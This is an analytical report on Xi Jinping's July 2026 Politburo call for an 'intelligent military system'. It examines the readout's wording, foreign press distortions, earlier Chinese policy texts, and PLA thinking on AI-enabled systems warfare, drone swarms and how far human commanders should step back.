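# Xi Jinping's call for an "intelligent military system": what China's army was told to build and how far it has got

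## What did Xi say, and to whom?

The "intelligent military system" (智能化军事体系) is Xi Jinping's phrase for the armed force he wants China to build, one that relies on artificial intelligence (AI) to connect and help run its weapons, networks and command. Xi, who leads the Chinese Communist Party, called for such a system on 30 July 2026 in a speech to the Politburo, the Party's body of some two dozen senior leaders. The speech came two days before the anniversary of the founding of China's army, at the 27th "collective study session" of the Politburo that took office after the Party's 20th congress in 2022. Before Xi spoke, Sun Zheng, from the strategic planning office of the Central Military Commission, lectured on modernizing the armed forces and made suggestions. The state news agency Xinhua published a summary in English, *Xi Focus* (2026), the next day. Almost everything outsiders know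 about the session comes from that summary and its longer Chinese counterpart.

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) comprises all of China's regular armed forces. It has four services (army, navy, air force and rocket force) and, since an overhaul in 2024, four specialised arms for space, cyber operations, information support and logistics, a structure that EurAsian Times (2025) described as "4+4". The Communist Party commands the PLA through the Central Military Commission (CMC), which Xi chairs. By 1 July 2026, Xi's anti-corruption purges had reduced the commission from seven members to two, Xi and one general, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Xi vows to strengthen China's military* (2026).

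Most of Xi's listeners were civilians. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Glossary* explains that, apart from its inner core, the Standing Committee, the Politburo consists largely of officials who run provinces, ministries or Party departments. Xi was telling the people who control much of China's money, industry and local government what he wanted from the armed forces, and in part of the speech he asked for their help.

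### Study sessions and readouts

The Politburo has held study sessions since 2002, usually on the same day as its regular meeting, where it coordinates policy, or the day after. At a study session, an expert lectures and ends with "work recommendations", the members discuss them, and the general secretary closes with a speech. The July 2026 session kept to this pattern. A copy of the Xinhua summary on the Chinese business site Yicai, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调 强化政治引领 深化创新发展 高质量推进国防和军队现代化* (2026), links to 30 July coverage of the regular July meeting, which was on the economy.

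Military subjects have become more common at these sessions under Xi. Hart (2021), in *The CCP's Shifting Priorities*, counted four sessions on security and military affairs among the 77 held under Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, and nine among Xi's first 74. Military sessions are also often held just before the army's anniversary. In July 2023 the subject was military governance, and a lecturer from the Academy of Military Sciences spoke. In July 2024 it was border, sea and air defence, and the speaker was an officer of the CMC's Joint Staff Department, according to *Xi Jinping Emphasized the Need to Strengthen our Sense of Responsibility*, a translation of the summary from CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS's list of sessions has no entry for July 2025. The date of the 2026 session is therefore less informative than its topic, which was military modernization as a whole. The Politburo had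 already held a session on AI in April 2025, with a lecture by a university professor. The account of that session in Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China* (2026) covers innovation, regulation and international cooperation but includes no military theme.

Lower-level officials treat these speeches as guidance. According to Hart, Politburo members and Party bodies propose topics, Xi probably gives the final approval, and ministries then study what he said. For example, Xi spoke about blockchain at a session in October 2019, and in June 2021 two government agencies cited the speech in policy guidance on the technology. The PLA passes Xi's phrases down in a similar way. After he told the 2022 Party congress that the PLA should speed up developing "unmanned intelligent combat forces", the navy's newspaper ran a series to explain the idea to its personnel. *Dominating the Battlefield*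 (Zhao and Su, 2024) was one of the articles.

A readout is the official summary of a meeting, and it carries less weight than an order. It condenses a speech whose full text the Party may never publish. The July 2026 readout does not define the intelligent military system or name a weapons programme, budget, responsible unit or completion date for it. The CMC may have issued orders containing all of these, before or since, but it is not obliged to publish them. The readout does show that Xi wanted the Party's senior officials, and everyone who studies his speeches, to know that the system was a priority.

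### The sentence, clause by clause

Xinhua published the Chinese readout, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调 强化政治引领 深化创新发展 高质量推进国防和军队现代化* (2026), at 12:04 on 31 July, and the English version just under three and a half hours later. Xi's call is one sentence long in both. The Chinese sentence opens with 要 ("must" or "should"), followed by three clauses.

| Chinese, from Xinhua | Close translation | English, from Xinhua |
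|---|---|---|
| 加强无人智能技术军事应用 | strengthen the military application of unmanned intelligent technology | "enhancing military application of unmanned intelligent technologies" |
| 深化网络信息体系建设运用 | deepen the building and use of the network information system | "advancing the development and application of the network information system" |
| 逐步构建智能化军事体系 | step by step, construct an intelligentized military system | "to gradually establish an intelligent military system" |

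In the first clause, 无人 means "without people" and 智能 means "intelligent". The ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence, 人工智能, appears nowhere in the readout. Foreign reporters who wrote "AI" were interpreting, but on good grounds, because the PLA has a settled vocabulary for its modernization, which it describes as three layers. Mechanization supplies machines such as tanks, ships and aircraft. Informatization connects them through digital networks so that units can share information. Intelligentization (智能化) adds AI to the machines and the networks. Each layer builds on the one before, but a force can work on all three at once. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, describes the integration of AI into operations and strategy as increasingly central to intelligentization,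 which it ranks among Xi's top priorities.

The "network information system" of the second clause is the PLA's name for the shared sensors, communications and data that connect its forces, which let a radar in one place guide a missile launched from another. The word 网络 can mean either "network" or "cyber". The Reuters report, which Gulf Times ran as *China's Xi urges deeper anti-graft fight in military, modernisation advance* (2026), has Xi asking for deeper use of "cyber-information systems", which an English reader could mistake for a call for more hacking.

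The third clause has the broadest object, an "intelligent military system". 体系 usually means a large whole made up of many smaller systems, so the term covers far more than a piece of software or a class of weapon. The suffix 化, like "-ize" in English, shows that something is becoming what the word describes. The adverb 逐步 ("gradually", "step by step") is the sentence's only indication of pace.

The relationship between the three clauses is less certain. In Chinese they are separated only by commas, which reads most naturally as a list of three tasks. Xinhua's translators made the third clause the purpose of the other two, so that the PLA should do more with unmanned technology and networks in order to establish the system. *Xi: Advance modernization of military* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, did the same. ThePrint's *Enhance use of AI to develop 'intelligent military': Xi tells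 PLA* (2026), which came from a Press Trust of India report, kept the list. Reuters presented unmanned technology and networks as parts of the system.

None of these versions is plainly wrong, since Chinese often leaves the link between clauses to the reader, and the last clause does sound like the result of the others. But the choice affects how one would measure progress. A reader of Xinhua's English might infer that the PLA would have its intelligent military system once it had enough drones and a good enough network. In the Chinese wording, constructing the system is a separate task, which could include changes in command, organisation and training that buying drones would not bring about. Reading the clauses as a list is safer, because the Chinese text is the one PLA officers study.

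### The rest of the speech

In the Chinese readout, Xi mentions the intelligent military system only after a long passage on politics. He calls political work the army's foundation, demands the Party's "absolute leadership" over the army and says the gun must always obey the Party. He then asks for a deeper fight against corruption. The passage on combat power comes next, and the speech ends with one on cooperation between the armed forces and civilian authorities.

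Xinhua's English version rearranges the Chinese text. It puts combat power and the intelligent military system directly after the account of Sun Zheng's lecture, moves Party control and corruption to the end, and omits the passage on civilian cooperation. The PLA's English website, China Military, carried the same text under the title *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026). China Daily kept the Chinese order and the civilian passage. Xinhua gave no reason for the rearrangement, and its editors may simply have put first what they thought foreigners would find newsworthy. Someone who read only the English could take technology for the main subject and loyalty for the customary closing words, although the Chinese text puts loyalty first.

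Xi also said that combat effectiveness is the standard for judging all modernization. Right after the sentence on the intelligent military system, he asked the PLA to integrate its combat capabilities, test and evaluate them under realistic conditions, and train hard. These demands apply to new drones and networks as well as older equipment.

He also wanted better supervision of major projects, so that whatever the PLA builds would meet a floor (托底) of quality, capability and integrity. He had made a similar point on 7 March 2026, when he told military delegates to China's legislature to closely watch fund flows, the exercise of power and quality control, as reported in China Daily's *Xi stresses enhancing political loyalty in military to advance defense modernization*. The purges had given him reason to doubt whether some of the PLA's money had been well spent.

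In the closing passage, Xi asks central government departments, local Party committees and local governments to support defence, and calls for an orderly division of labour between them and the armed forces. Much of this is standard wording. The Chinese phrase for that division of labour, in which each side performs its own duties and cooperates closely, is identical to the one in the July 2023 readout, which CSIS's *Xi Jinping Emphasized Comprehensively Strengthening Military Governance* reproduces in Chinese and English. The passage does not mention companies, and is weak evidence of any new push to bring civilian technology companies into military work.

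### From one sentence to a headline

Much of the foreign press focused on the sentence about technology. Byoviral's *Xi Urges Military to Step Up Use of Unmanned, AI Technologies* (2026), a news aggregator page, lists six headlines about the session. Three, from Bloomberg, the South China Morning Post and Military Watch Magazine, concern AI. The two from China Daily's sites refer to military modernization in general, and Reuters led with corruption. James Char, a scholar of the Chinese military in Singapore, told Reuters he expected "substantial resources" to go into military capabilities, but thought the leadership's main concern was whom to appoint to the depleted CMC.

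Some news reports changed Xi's wording. He asked the PLA to "strengthen" its use of unmanned intelligent technology. The Spanish agency EFE reported that he urged the army to "accelerate" the military use of AI "and other unmanned technologies", as if AI were a kind of unmanned technology. ABC Color published that report in Paraguay as *Xi Jinping insta al Ejército chino a acelerar el uso militar* (2026). The Press Trust of India also conflated the two when it explained that unmanned technologies "broadly mean AI tools". Bloomberg's report, published in Malaysia as The Star's *Xi urges military to step up use of unmanned, AI technologies*, has "unmanned" in the headline but "autonomous" in its first sentence.

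That last substitution changes the meaning. An unmanned system is a vehicle with no crew aboard, while an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without a further human decision. A drone is unmanned but not an autonomous weapon if a pilot flies it by radio and chooses each target. Some crewed ships carry a defensive gun that, once a sailor has switched it to automatic, selects and fires at incoming missiles by itself. Xi's phrase covers uncrewed machines and technology with some intelligence in it. The readout contains no word for autonomy and does not address how much decision-making should be left to weapons.

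Xi said the intelligent military system should be built "gradually", but some accounts gave it a deadline of 2027. Censor.NET's *Artificial intelligence and drones by 2027*, a Ukrainian news story that cites Bloomberg, puts the year in its headline and has Xi addressing the military leadership instead of the Politburo. OECD's *China Accelerates AI Integration in Military Modernization* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents and hazards, also gives 2027 as the date for the system. The year appears in the coverage because Xi told the PLA, in a separate passage, to meet on schedule the modernization goal set for its hundredth anniversary on 1 August 2027. The Chinese readout places the whole speech in the period of the 15th Five-Year Plan, 2026 to 2030, a detail that Xinhua's English version omits, but that planning period does not set a delivery date for the system.

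Within days the press was also linking other news to the speech. On 4 August Semafor's *China's military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026) reported on software that helps commanders and pilots rank targets and allocate resources, and noted that it came after Xi's call. The order of events is correct, but work on the system must have begun before Xi spoke, because five days is far too short to develop it.

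## How much of the instruction was new?

Xi had already asked for most of what he called for in July 2026. In his report to the 2022 Party congress, he told the PLA to develop unmanned, intelligent forces faster and to coordinate work on the network information system. The defence ministry had publicly used the phrase "intelligent military system" by November 2020. The main change in 2026 was that Xi gave it to the PLA as a task, whereas officials in 2020 had used it to describe where the world's armed forces were heading.

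### The official texts, 2017 to 2026

The Party congress meets every five years and hears a long policy report from Xi. A plenum is a full meeting of the Central Committee, the few hundred officials who act for the Party between congresses. Plenums in October 2020 and October 2025 each adopted proposals for the next five-year plan.

| Date | Document | Wording, in close translation | What changed |
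|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | Xi's report to the 19th Party congress | speed up the development of military intelligentization (加快军事智能化发展) | Intelligentization appears as a task, with no target date |
| July 2019 | Defence white paper | intelligentized war is beginning to appear (智能化战争初现端倪) | The government adds a judgement about how war is changing |
| October 2020 | Plenum's proposals for 2021–2025 | speed up the integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization | Intelligentization joins the two older layers in the modernization formula |
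| October 2022 | Xi's report to the 20th Party congress | speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces | Xi adds a clause on unmanned forces |
| October 2025 | Plenum's proposals for 2026–2030 | as in 2020 | Nothing in the formula |
| March 2026 | Defence budget briefing | advance the integrated development of the three layers | Intelligentization appears among the purposes of defence spending |
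| July 2026 | Readout of the Politburo study session | step by step, construct an intelligentized military system | Xi gives the PLA the system as a task |

Accounts differ about when intelligentization entered Chinese policy. The 2017 congress report already had a sentence on military intelligentization, separate from its list of mechanization and informatization. That sentence also mentioned the network information system as the basis for joint operations. Chuang, Chen and Hsu (2022), three Taiwanese officers, quote it in *中國大陸「機械化信息化智能化融合發展」之研究*, their history of the three-layer formula. Takagi (2022), in *Xi Jinping’s Vision for Artificial Intelligence in the PLA*, compared the 2017 and 2022 reports and correctly concluded that the 2022 report added intelligentization to the list.

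The 2019 white paper, the government's public account of its defence policy, gave the PLA no new task in this field. But NIDS, a Japanese defence research institute, singled out its remark on intelligentized war as a new official view of warfare, because the PLA has traditionally based its strategy on its view of what wars are like. The white paper may also be the source of the form of Xi's later phrase. In Xinhua's bilingual text, its chapter on reform describes the PLA as constructing a "modern military force structure" and a "modernized weaponry and equipment system". Both phrases use the Chinese noun 体系 ("system") and the verb 构建 ("construct"), as does Xi's phrase of July 2026, which has "intelligentized" in place of "modern".

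The largest change came in 2020. At a Politburo study session on modernizing defence and the armed forces on 30 July, Xi called for faster integrated development of all three layers. By the plenum in October, the formula was in the draft of the national plan. *Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines*, an issue of the Chinese politics newsletter Pekingnology, compared this with the adoption of mechanization as a goal in the 1950s and of informatization at the end of the century. PLA writers attributed the change partly to recent wars. One, a researcher at the Academy of Military Sciences, called the fighting between Armenia and Azerbaijan a textbook example of drone warfare. English readers could easily have missed the new term, since Xinhua's *China to accelerate modernization of national defense, armed forces* (2020) translated it as "smart".

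The July 2026 sentence is closest to one in the 2022 congress report. In Takagi's English quotation, Xi wanted the PLA to "speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities" and to promote "coordinated development and application of the network information system". The 2026 sentence mentions unmanned technology and the network in the same order, and adds a clause about constructing an intelligent military system.

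Xi also changed some verbs. In 2022 he called for the PLA to "speed up" unmanned forces, and in 2026 he asked it to "strengthen" its use of unmanned technology. This change is not good evidence of a slowdown, because his verbs have shifted before with no steady direction. The verb attached to the three-layer formula was "speed up" in 2020, "adhere to" in 2022, "speed up" again in 2025 and "advance" in March 2026. The PLA's purchases are a much better guide to its pace.

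Much of the rest of the speech was even older. The demand that the gun always obey the Party and the call for an integrated "national strategic system" both appear in the military section of the 2022 report. The Party journal Qiushi reprinted that section on 1 August 2024, Army Day, and Xinhua announced the reprint as an important article by Xi. A Chinese leader's words can therefore be reported as news again even when policy has not changed.

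### The earliest uses of the phrase

The term 智能化军事体系 ("intelligent military system") was in official use by 26 November 2020. At a press conference that day, the defence ministry's spokesman, Ren Guoqiang, said that building an intelligent military system had become "a major trend in world military development". The same day, Xu Qiliang, then a vice-chairman of the CMC, wrote in the Party newspaper People's Daily that such systems were starting to emerge and that China had to keep up with the times. Pekingnology translated both passages. Both men argued that the PLA should integrate its three layers faster, but neither said that it was building such a system.

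An earlier use is quite possible. The PLA's newspaper was discussing an "intelligentization" revolution in warfare by January 2016, and the phrase is easy to form in Chinese. It could also easily have been lost in translation. *Chinese general* (Zhao, 2020), an English account of an article by Xu, reports his observation that intelligent technologies "are reshaping military systems around the world", which gives no hint of a set term.

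It is unclear whether Xi had used the phrase in public before July 2026. It does not appear in the passages on military modernization in his 2017 and 2022 congress reports, or in the three-layer formula of the plan proposals. But he often speaks to military audiences, and the Party publishes some of those speeches only in summary or not at all. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the phrase had been in the PLA's official vocabulary for more than five years when he used it in front of the Politburo.

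### The three-step timetable

According to Xinhua's July readout, Xi listed a new "three-step" strategy for military modernization among the Party's achievements since 2012. The PLA is now meant to reach the goal for its hundredth anniversary by 2027, "basically" complete its modernization by 2035, and be a world-class force by the middle of the century.

The timetable has changed over the years. The 2006 white paper, published before Xi came to power, had already set a mid-century target of building a force able to win informatized wars, as Chuang and colleagues recount. In 2017 Xi set targets for 2020, 2035 and 2050. Those for 2020 were to basically achieve mechanization, make major progress in informatization and greatly improve the PLA's strategic capabilities. The October 2020 plenum then introduced a goal for 2027. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, pointed out in China Daily's *Military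 development to safeguard peace* (2020) that this goal had not appeared in such documents before. Takagi noticed that in 2022 Xi gave no deadline for the last step, building a world-class force, and said only that China would do so more quickly.

The public content of the 2027 goal is very broad. In November 2020, Ren said it involved integrating the three layers and modernizing military theory, organization, personnel and weapons. He also said that quality and efficiency should come first and that defence should grow in step with the economy. The Lowy Institute's *Building Xi's "world-class" military with a "red soul"* summarises a later People's Daily article that set out four parts of the goal. The article began with politics, stating that a strong military "must first be politically strong".

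These explanations include no figures for ships, missiles or drones and no required level of AI. The published goal also doesn't include a date for using force against Taiwan. The CMC may well have set far more exact targets in secret, but the public commitment is to general improvement by a set date.

This leaves the Party free to decide whether the PLA has met the goal, and there is a precedent. In July 2019 the white paper still described mechanization as unfinished. Sixteen months later, shortly before the 2020 deadline, the ministry announced that the PLA had "basically" achieved it. In 2022 Takagi suspected that parts of the force had yet to mechanize, because Xi still listed mechanization among the PLA's tasks. An announcement in August 2027 that the PLA has reached its centenary goal would likewise reveal little about its progress with AI.

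This timetable gives no separate date for the intelligent military system. Xi wanted "decisive progress" towards the 2035 goal within the current five-year plan, but gave no pace for the system beyond "gradually". That wording makes completion by 2027 unlikely, since the anniversary was only a year away when he spoke. Completion by 2035 or mid-century fits better, though the text supports neither as a deadline. Some results could still come early, because a force can put individual drones or software into service long before the whole system exists.

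One reason for patience is that PLA writers describe intelligentization as being at an early stage. In November 2020 the researcher who cited the war between Armenia and Azerbaijan wrote that the PLA's intelligent development "has just started". In March 2026 Zhang Junshe, a military commentator, used almost the same words in the state-run Global Times's *国防支出首提“智能化”* (2026). He said mechanization was basically complete and informatization had made important progress, but intelligentization had only just begun. "Just started" may be a modest stock phrase, and the PLA certainly acquired new unmanned equipment in the years between. Still, Zhang did not think five years of official attention had brought the PLA very far towards an intelligent force.

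### The 2026 defence budget

Zhang Junshe was commenting on a briefing held on 10 March 2026. At that briefing Zhang Xiaogang, spokesman for the military delegation to China's legislature, explained what that year's increase in defence spending was for. He listed the integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization first. According to Global Times, this was the first time such an explanation had included intelligentization.

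The rest of the list covered most of what an army does. The money was to improve the joint operations system and expand "new-domain, new-quality" forces, the PLA's term for units that fight in new areas or with new technology. It would also speed up work on advanced weapons, defence research and logistics, and pay for political rectification, realistic training and better military education. Zhang Xiaogang also promised tighter control over spending.

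The commentator Zhang Junshe's remarks on the new forces come close to what Xi would ask for in July. He said the PLA needed these forces in quantity, because a few pieces of equipment cannot make up a system, and that it also had to train them under realistic conditions and get them to work together.

Appearing in the budget is better evidence of priority than a mention in a speech, but the evidence here is limited. Global Times gives no sum for any of the purposes, and the heading is broad enough to include a new ship or radio network with little AI in it. An outsider cannot tell from the briefing how much the PLA meant to spend on intelligentization in 2026, or whether it was more than in 2025, when the word was missing from the list but the PLA was already buying such equipment.

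### The ministry's statement of August 2026

On 7 August, a week after the readout, a journalist asked the defence ministry how the armed forces would study and carry out Xi's speech. The spokesperson, Senior Colonel Chen Xi, gave a two-paragraph reply, which the PLA's Chinese-language news site published as *国防部：推动基本实现国防和军队现代化取得决定性进展* (2026).

Chen repeated Xi's phrase about the intelligent military system word for word, including "gradually", but replaced the clauses on unmanned technology and the network information system with a promise to speed up the "effective supply" of advanced combat power. Keeping the phrase without those technologies fits the reading of the system as a task in its own right. But Chen was condensing a long speech into a short answer and may simply have kept the most general words.

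The statement mentions no programme, sum of money, unit or date. It also omits the 2027 goal, referring only to "decisive progress" towards basic modernization and faster work on a world-class force. It is limited evidence, because a ministry spokesperson would be expected to endorse any speech by Xi. But it does show that within eight days the ministry was using the phrase in its own account of what the armed forces were doing.

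### Routine repetition or a higher priority?

Both the timing and the wording of the speech can be read as routine. Military sessions often fall just before Army Day, and the Xinhua readout for 2024 has the same holiday greetings and much the same opening as the one for 2026. A speech on modernization as a whole could hardly have left out intelligentization, which had been in the official formula for six years. On this reading, Xi covered the expected topics and the foreign press mistook one sentence for news.

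There are also signs that the subject had risen in priority. Intelligentization had entered the explanation of the budget four months earlier. Xi then took a term that the ministry had applied to the world in general and made it an aim for the PLA, in front of the officials who run China's ministries and provinces. Xinhua's readout of the April 2025 session on AI, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), had no passage on the armed forces. That contrast is only weak evidence of the same change, since a meeting about civilian AI policy might omit them in any year.

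The two readings are compatible, and the most likely answer is a modest rise in priority within a routine speech. The direction dates from 2017 and the formula from 2020. By 2026 the PLA's leaders seem to have been confident enough of both to name a finished product, though they didn't say when they expected it. This was a smaller step than in 2020, when Xi spoke to the Politburo before the plan proposals came out, and they included his formula three months later. In 2026 he spoke nine months after the Central Committee had adopted its proposals.

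An order or a regulation would be stronger evidence than any of these texts. The PLA sometimes discloses that one exists, as it did in November 2020, when the CMC issued a trial outline for joint operations that took effect on the 7th. Another test will be whether Xi's phrase appears in the main report at the next Party congress, due in 2027. If it does, ministries and military units will have to treat it as policy for the following five years.

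## How is an "intelligent military system" meant to fight?

Chinese military writers expect an intelligent military system to win by breaking the links that hold an enemy's forces together faster than the enemy can react. In their account, software finds targets and matches weapons to them, uncrewed machines do much of the fighting, and people set the aims and command from further back.

Most of this is theory, not yet doctrine. Chai and Hsieh (2024), in *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization*, a study from a Taiwanese defence institute, thought the PLA might one day change its strategic guideline from winning informatized wars to winning intelligentized ones. Officers and researchers develop the theory in military newspapers, journals and textbooks, and they disagree with each other. Iida, in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, surveyed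 articles published mainly between 2017 and early 2020, and Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 from 2024 and 2025. Such writing may become more uniform, since the PLA introduced regulations on military theory in March 2026, which cover content and publication procedures, according to Tang (2026) in *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare*.

### War between systems

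The last word of Xi's phrase, 体系 (tixi), means a system made of smaller systems and has a long history in PLA thinking. *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (Engstrom 2018), a RAND study of PLA textbooks and journals, contrasts it with 系统 (xitong), a single system that carries out specific functions. Which word applies depends on the level being described. For example, a personal computer is a tixi in relation to its screen and hard drive, but a xitong in relation to the office network it belongs to. Chinese authors sometimes use both words for the same thing.

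The PLA would fight a war with a tixi called the "operational system" (作战体系), assembled for that particular conflict. Parts of it, such as reconnaissance, also exist in peacetime. Most texts list five components: command, firepower, reconnaissance and intelligence, support, and "information confrontation", which includes jamming and cyberattack.

PLA writers came to this view after watching American-led coalitions defeat Iraq in 1991 and Yugoslavia in 1999. Yugoslavia's forces survived the bombing relatively intact, yet their government lost the war. The writers concluded that an army can be beaten without being annihilated if its parts can no longer work together. They call this kind of war "systems confrontation" (体系对抗) and their method for winning it "system destruction warfare" (体系破击战).

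Engstrom found four kinds of target in PLA texts. Planners can cut the flow of information inside the enemy's system. They can attack its essential capabilities, such as command, reconnaissance and firepower, or the nodes and networks through which those capabilities work. They can also disrupt the timing of the enemy's cycle of finding targets, striking them and checking the results. If ten missile launchers depend on one radar, a single strike on the radar might make all ten useless, while destroying the launchers themselves would take ten strikes. But the advantage disappears if the launchers can get their data from a second radar, so both sides have good reason to build spare links.

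The same reasoning applies to the PLA. Its authors expect a well-integrated system to be worth more than the sum of its parts, but admit that it can be worth less once a component fails. In *PLA Systems Attack*, a set of lecture slides from 2026, Wuthnow therefore writes that the enemy loses the will and ability to resist when its system stops working, provided that the PLA's own system keeps working. The slides also describe a newer idea, "multi-domain integrated joint operations", which uses AI and large amounts of data to analyse an enemy's system and choose targets in it.

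Jamestown Foundation's *Dissipative Warfare* (2025) describes a Chinese theorist's recent variant of system destruction, which takes the idea further. The theorist argues that victory will go to the side that keeps its own forces in order while spreading disorder among the enemy's. In this view, success means paralyzing the enemy at low cost, and the size of each side's resources matters less.

### The network and what AI adds

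The network information system carries the data that each component of an operational system needs from the others. According to Wang and colleagues, Xi called the Information Support Force, one of the PLA's four specialised arms, a key pillar in planning, building and running this network. In 2025 Zhou Xiaoli of the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a PLA university, described an intelligent battlefield network as the foundation of the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to confirming its destruction.

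Once everything is connected, sensors soon deliver more data than a staff can read. Chai and Hsieh therefore describe computing power as the core of intelligentized war. One Chinese author they cite expects it to matter more than firepower, mobility and information combined, which is a bold forecast because computing power still needs weapons to destroy a target.

The practical proposals would use AI to combine reports from different sensors into one picture, recognise objects in it and suggest a response. In 2025 two officers from an air defence brigade opposite Taiwan described a system that works through "orders" and "dispatch", words familiar in China from taxi and food delivery apps. Commanders would issue a running list of targets rather than choose a weapon for each one in advance. Software would compare the available weapons, estimate the damage each could do and assign the task.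 Another author in Iida's survey, Li Minghai of the PLA's National Defense University, imagined a "cloud brain" that links scattered units and quickly rearranges its connections after a cyberattack.

In such a force, aircraft fight less independently. A PLA article quoted by The Washington Times (2026) describes stealth aircraft as "operational endpoints" of a network. They would spread out over a wide area and fire at enemies beyond visual range with help from sensors elsewhere.

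None of this works if the data does not arrive. Wang and colleagues found PLA researchers still working on bandwidth, delays and interference, and reasonably took this as a sign that communications remain a problem. More autonomy would reduce the need for communications, because a drone that recognises targets on board does not have to send video back. But commanders who lose contact with such a drone cannot correct it or recall it.

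### The main ideas

PLA writers often explain the value of speed with the OODA loop, a model of combat devised by the American fighter pilot John Boyd. Each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts, and the side that completes the cycle faster leaves the other reacting to a situation that has already changed. In 2024 Major General Zeng Haiqing wrote that intelligent systems would shorten the loop and allow "instant kills". In 2019 Dong Jianmin argued that people cannot absorb large amounts of rapidly changing information, so decisions that rely on the commander alone come too late. Dong therefore expected joint decisions by humans and machines to replace the traditional chain of command, in which orders pass down level by level.

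Proposals for dividing work between people and machines start from what each does well. Li Minghai credited people with creativity and flexibility, and machines with speed, precision and freedom from fatigue. Two other writers in the PLA's newspaper thought machines would change from servants into partners, sometimes carrying out missions alone. PLA researchers also study how foreign forces combine people and machines. *Constructing and enlightening the manned/unmanned aerial vehicle collaborative combat system* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the American raid of January 2026 that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Its abstract praises the raid's combination of crewed aircraft and drones for awareness, coordination and low risk. However, a short raid by a much stronger country is a favourable test, and it offers little evidence of how drones would perform in a long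 war between equals.

Drone swarms are the best-known part of the theory. A July 2019 article in the PLA's newspaper listed three advantages they have over expensive precision weapons: drones can cost less than air-to-ground missiles, a swarm can keep going after losing some of them, and a widely dispersed swarm is hard to stop. Lan Shunzheng, a researcher at a Chinese think tank, argued that if cheap drones can neutralise costly weapons, or make the enemy use expensive interceptors, the attacker gains even when many of the drones fail.

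This is attrition, which fits awkwardly with the aim of paralysing an enemy through a few well-chosen strikes. The two can work together if a swarm exhausts the air defences around an important radar or command post. But attrition favours the side with the larger stock and faster factories, a kind of advantage that the theorist of dissipative warfare thought would matter less.

Machines would also take over the front line. Li Fenglei, of the state missile maker CASIC, predicted that people would retreat to the rear to decide strategy and command campaigns while machines did the tactical fighting. In Chai and Hsieh's summary, the human becomes a "designer" who puts plans into the weapons beforehand as algorithms and data. PLA authors compare this with Sun Tzu's advice to win by calculation before the battle. But the people who write the algorithms must foresee what the enemy will do, and the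 enemy will try to surprise them. In 2024, NUDT researchers expected the change to be gradual, with unmanned systems first matching crewed ones in number and becoming the "main actors" only as their autonomy improved.

The last main idea is to attack the judgement of enemy commanders, in what PLA writers call the "cognitive domain". Li Yi wrote in January 2020 that the aim was to weaken commanders' ability to decide and their will to resist. False signals, maps or videos could do this, as could cutting off true information. Dong wrote of controlling an enemy's thoughts and consciousness, which is much harder to believe. The methods Dong named, such as analysing enemy decisions in real time and taking over a command centre's computers, would at best control what its officers see.

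### A worked example: a strike on a ship

Suppose a satellite passes over an enemy destroyer 600 km from the coast. The destroyer moves at 60 km/h, or one kilometre a minute, and the available missiles fly at 900 km/h. These figures are invented.

In the first version, every post is on the same network and people do the work at each step. The satellite image takes ten minutes to reach the ground, and analysts need another ten to spot the ship. A drone takes ten minutes to fly close enough for a second look. Specialists then take 15 minutes to identify the ship by comparing the drone's pictures with intercepted radio signals. Staff officers need 20 minutes to work out which launchers are in range, how many missiles to fire and by what route, and the commander takes ten to question the plan and approve it. The crew takes five minutes to launch the missiles, which fly for 40. The drone then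 needs ten minutes to get a clear view of the damage, and analysts another ten to assess it.

In the second version, AI searches the image, compares the evidence, drafts the plan, prepares the launch data and assesses the damage, but the commander still approves the strike.

| Step | Networked staff (invented) | AI at each step (invented) | Main delay that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 20 min | 11 min | getting the image to the ground |
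| Identification | 25 min | 12 min | the drone's flight to the ship |
| Decision | 30 min | 11 min | the commander's review |
| Attack | 45 min | 42 min | the missiles' flight |
| Damage check | 20 min | 12 min | getting a clear view |
| Total | 140 min | 88 min | |

AI saves 52 minutes here, most of it in identification and planning. The remaining 88 minutes are largely physical, with 70 spent moving images, drones and missiles and getting a clear view. The AI's analysis and planning take only six minutes, so software ten times as fast would save about five more. A missile five times as fast would save 32 minutes without any AI.

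The ship also keeps moving. If nobody watches it after the drone's second look, it can travel 90 km before the missiles arrive in the first version and 55 km in the second, and either distance could easily put it outside the area a missile can search. A drone that stayed with the ship and kept sending its position would solve the problem in both versions, so in this example a reliable link matters more than all the time AI saves.

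AI would help far more if there were 40 ships. A human staff would have to analyse them one by one or bring in more people, while software could analyse them almost simultaneously. Much of the gain would then come from the force being able to handle more targets, which discussions of faster loops often leave out.

The commander's ten minutes may be hard to shorten. In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College study, Pfaff (2026) expects AI to let staffs spend less time assembling information and more time interpreting it and judging uncertainty. Wang and colleagues also thought existing AI was much better suited to finding and classifying targets than to making tactical decisions, which need a sound model of how a situation will develop. They allowed that some firing decisions are simple enough for software. They were describing the AI of late 2025, so what it can do well may already have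 changed.

### How far should people step back?

Removing the commander's review would shorten the example to 78 minutes. The time saved would rarely decide a strike on a ship, but a ten-minute review is far too long when a missile is about to hit one's own ship. Yuan Yun and two co-authors, writing in the PLA's newspaper in 2019, based their line partly on this difference.

They divided command into three levels. At the tactical level, they wanted AI to hold authority in air defence, missile defence and network defence, where human reactions are too slow. They made exceptions for politically sensitive cases, special objectives and complex surroundings. At the campaign level, which includes planning operations and allocating resources, commanders could hand over part of their authority to AI. At the strategic level, people would keep control, including over when to start and stop fighting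 and the use of weapons that could kill on a large scale. Under these rules, software could defend a Chinese ship from missiles on its own, but a person would probably have to approve an attack on a foreign destroyer because of the political consequences.

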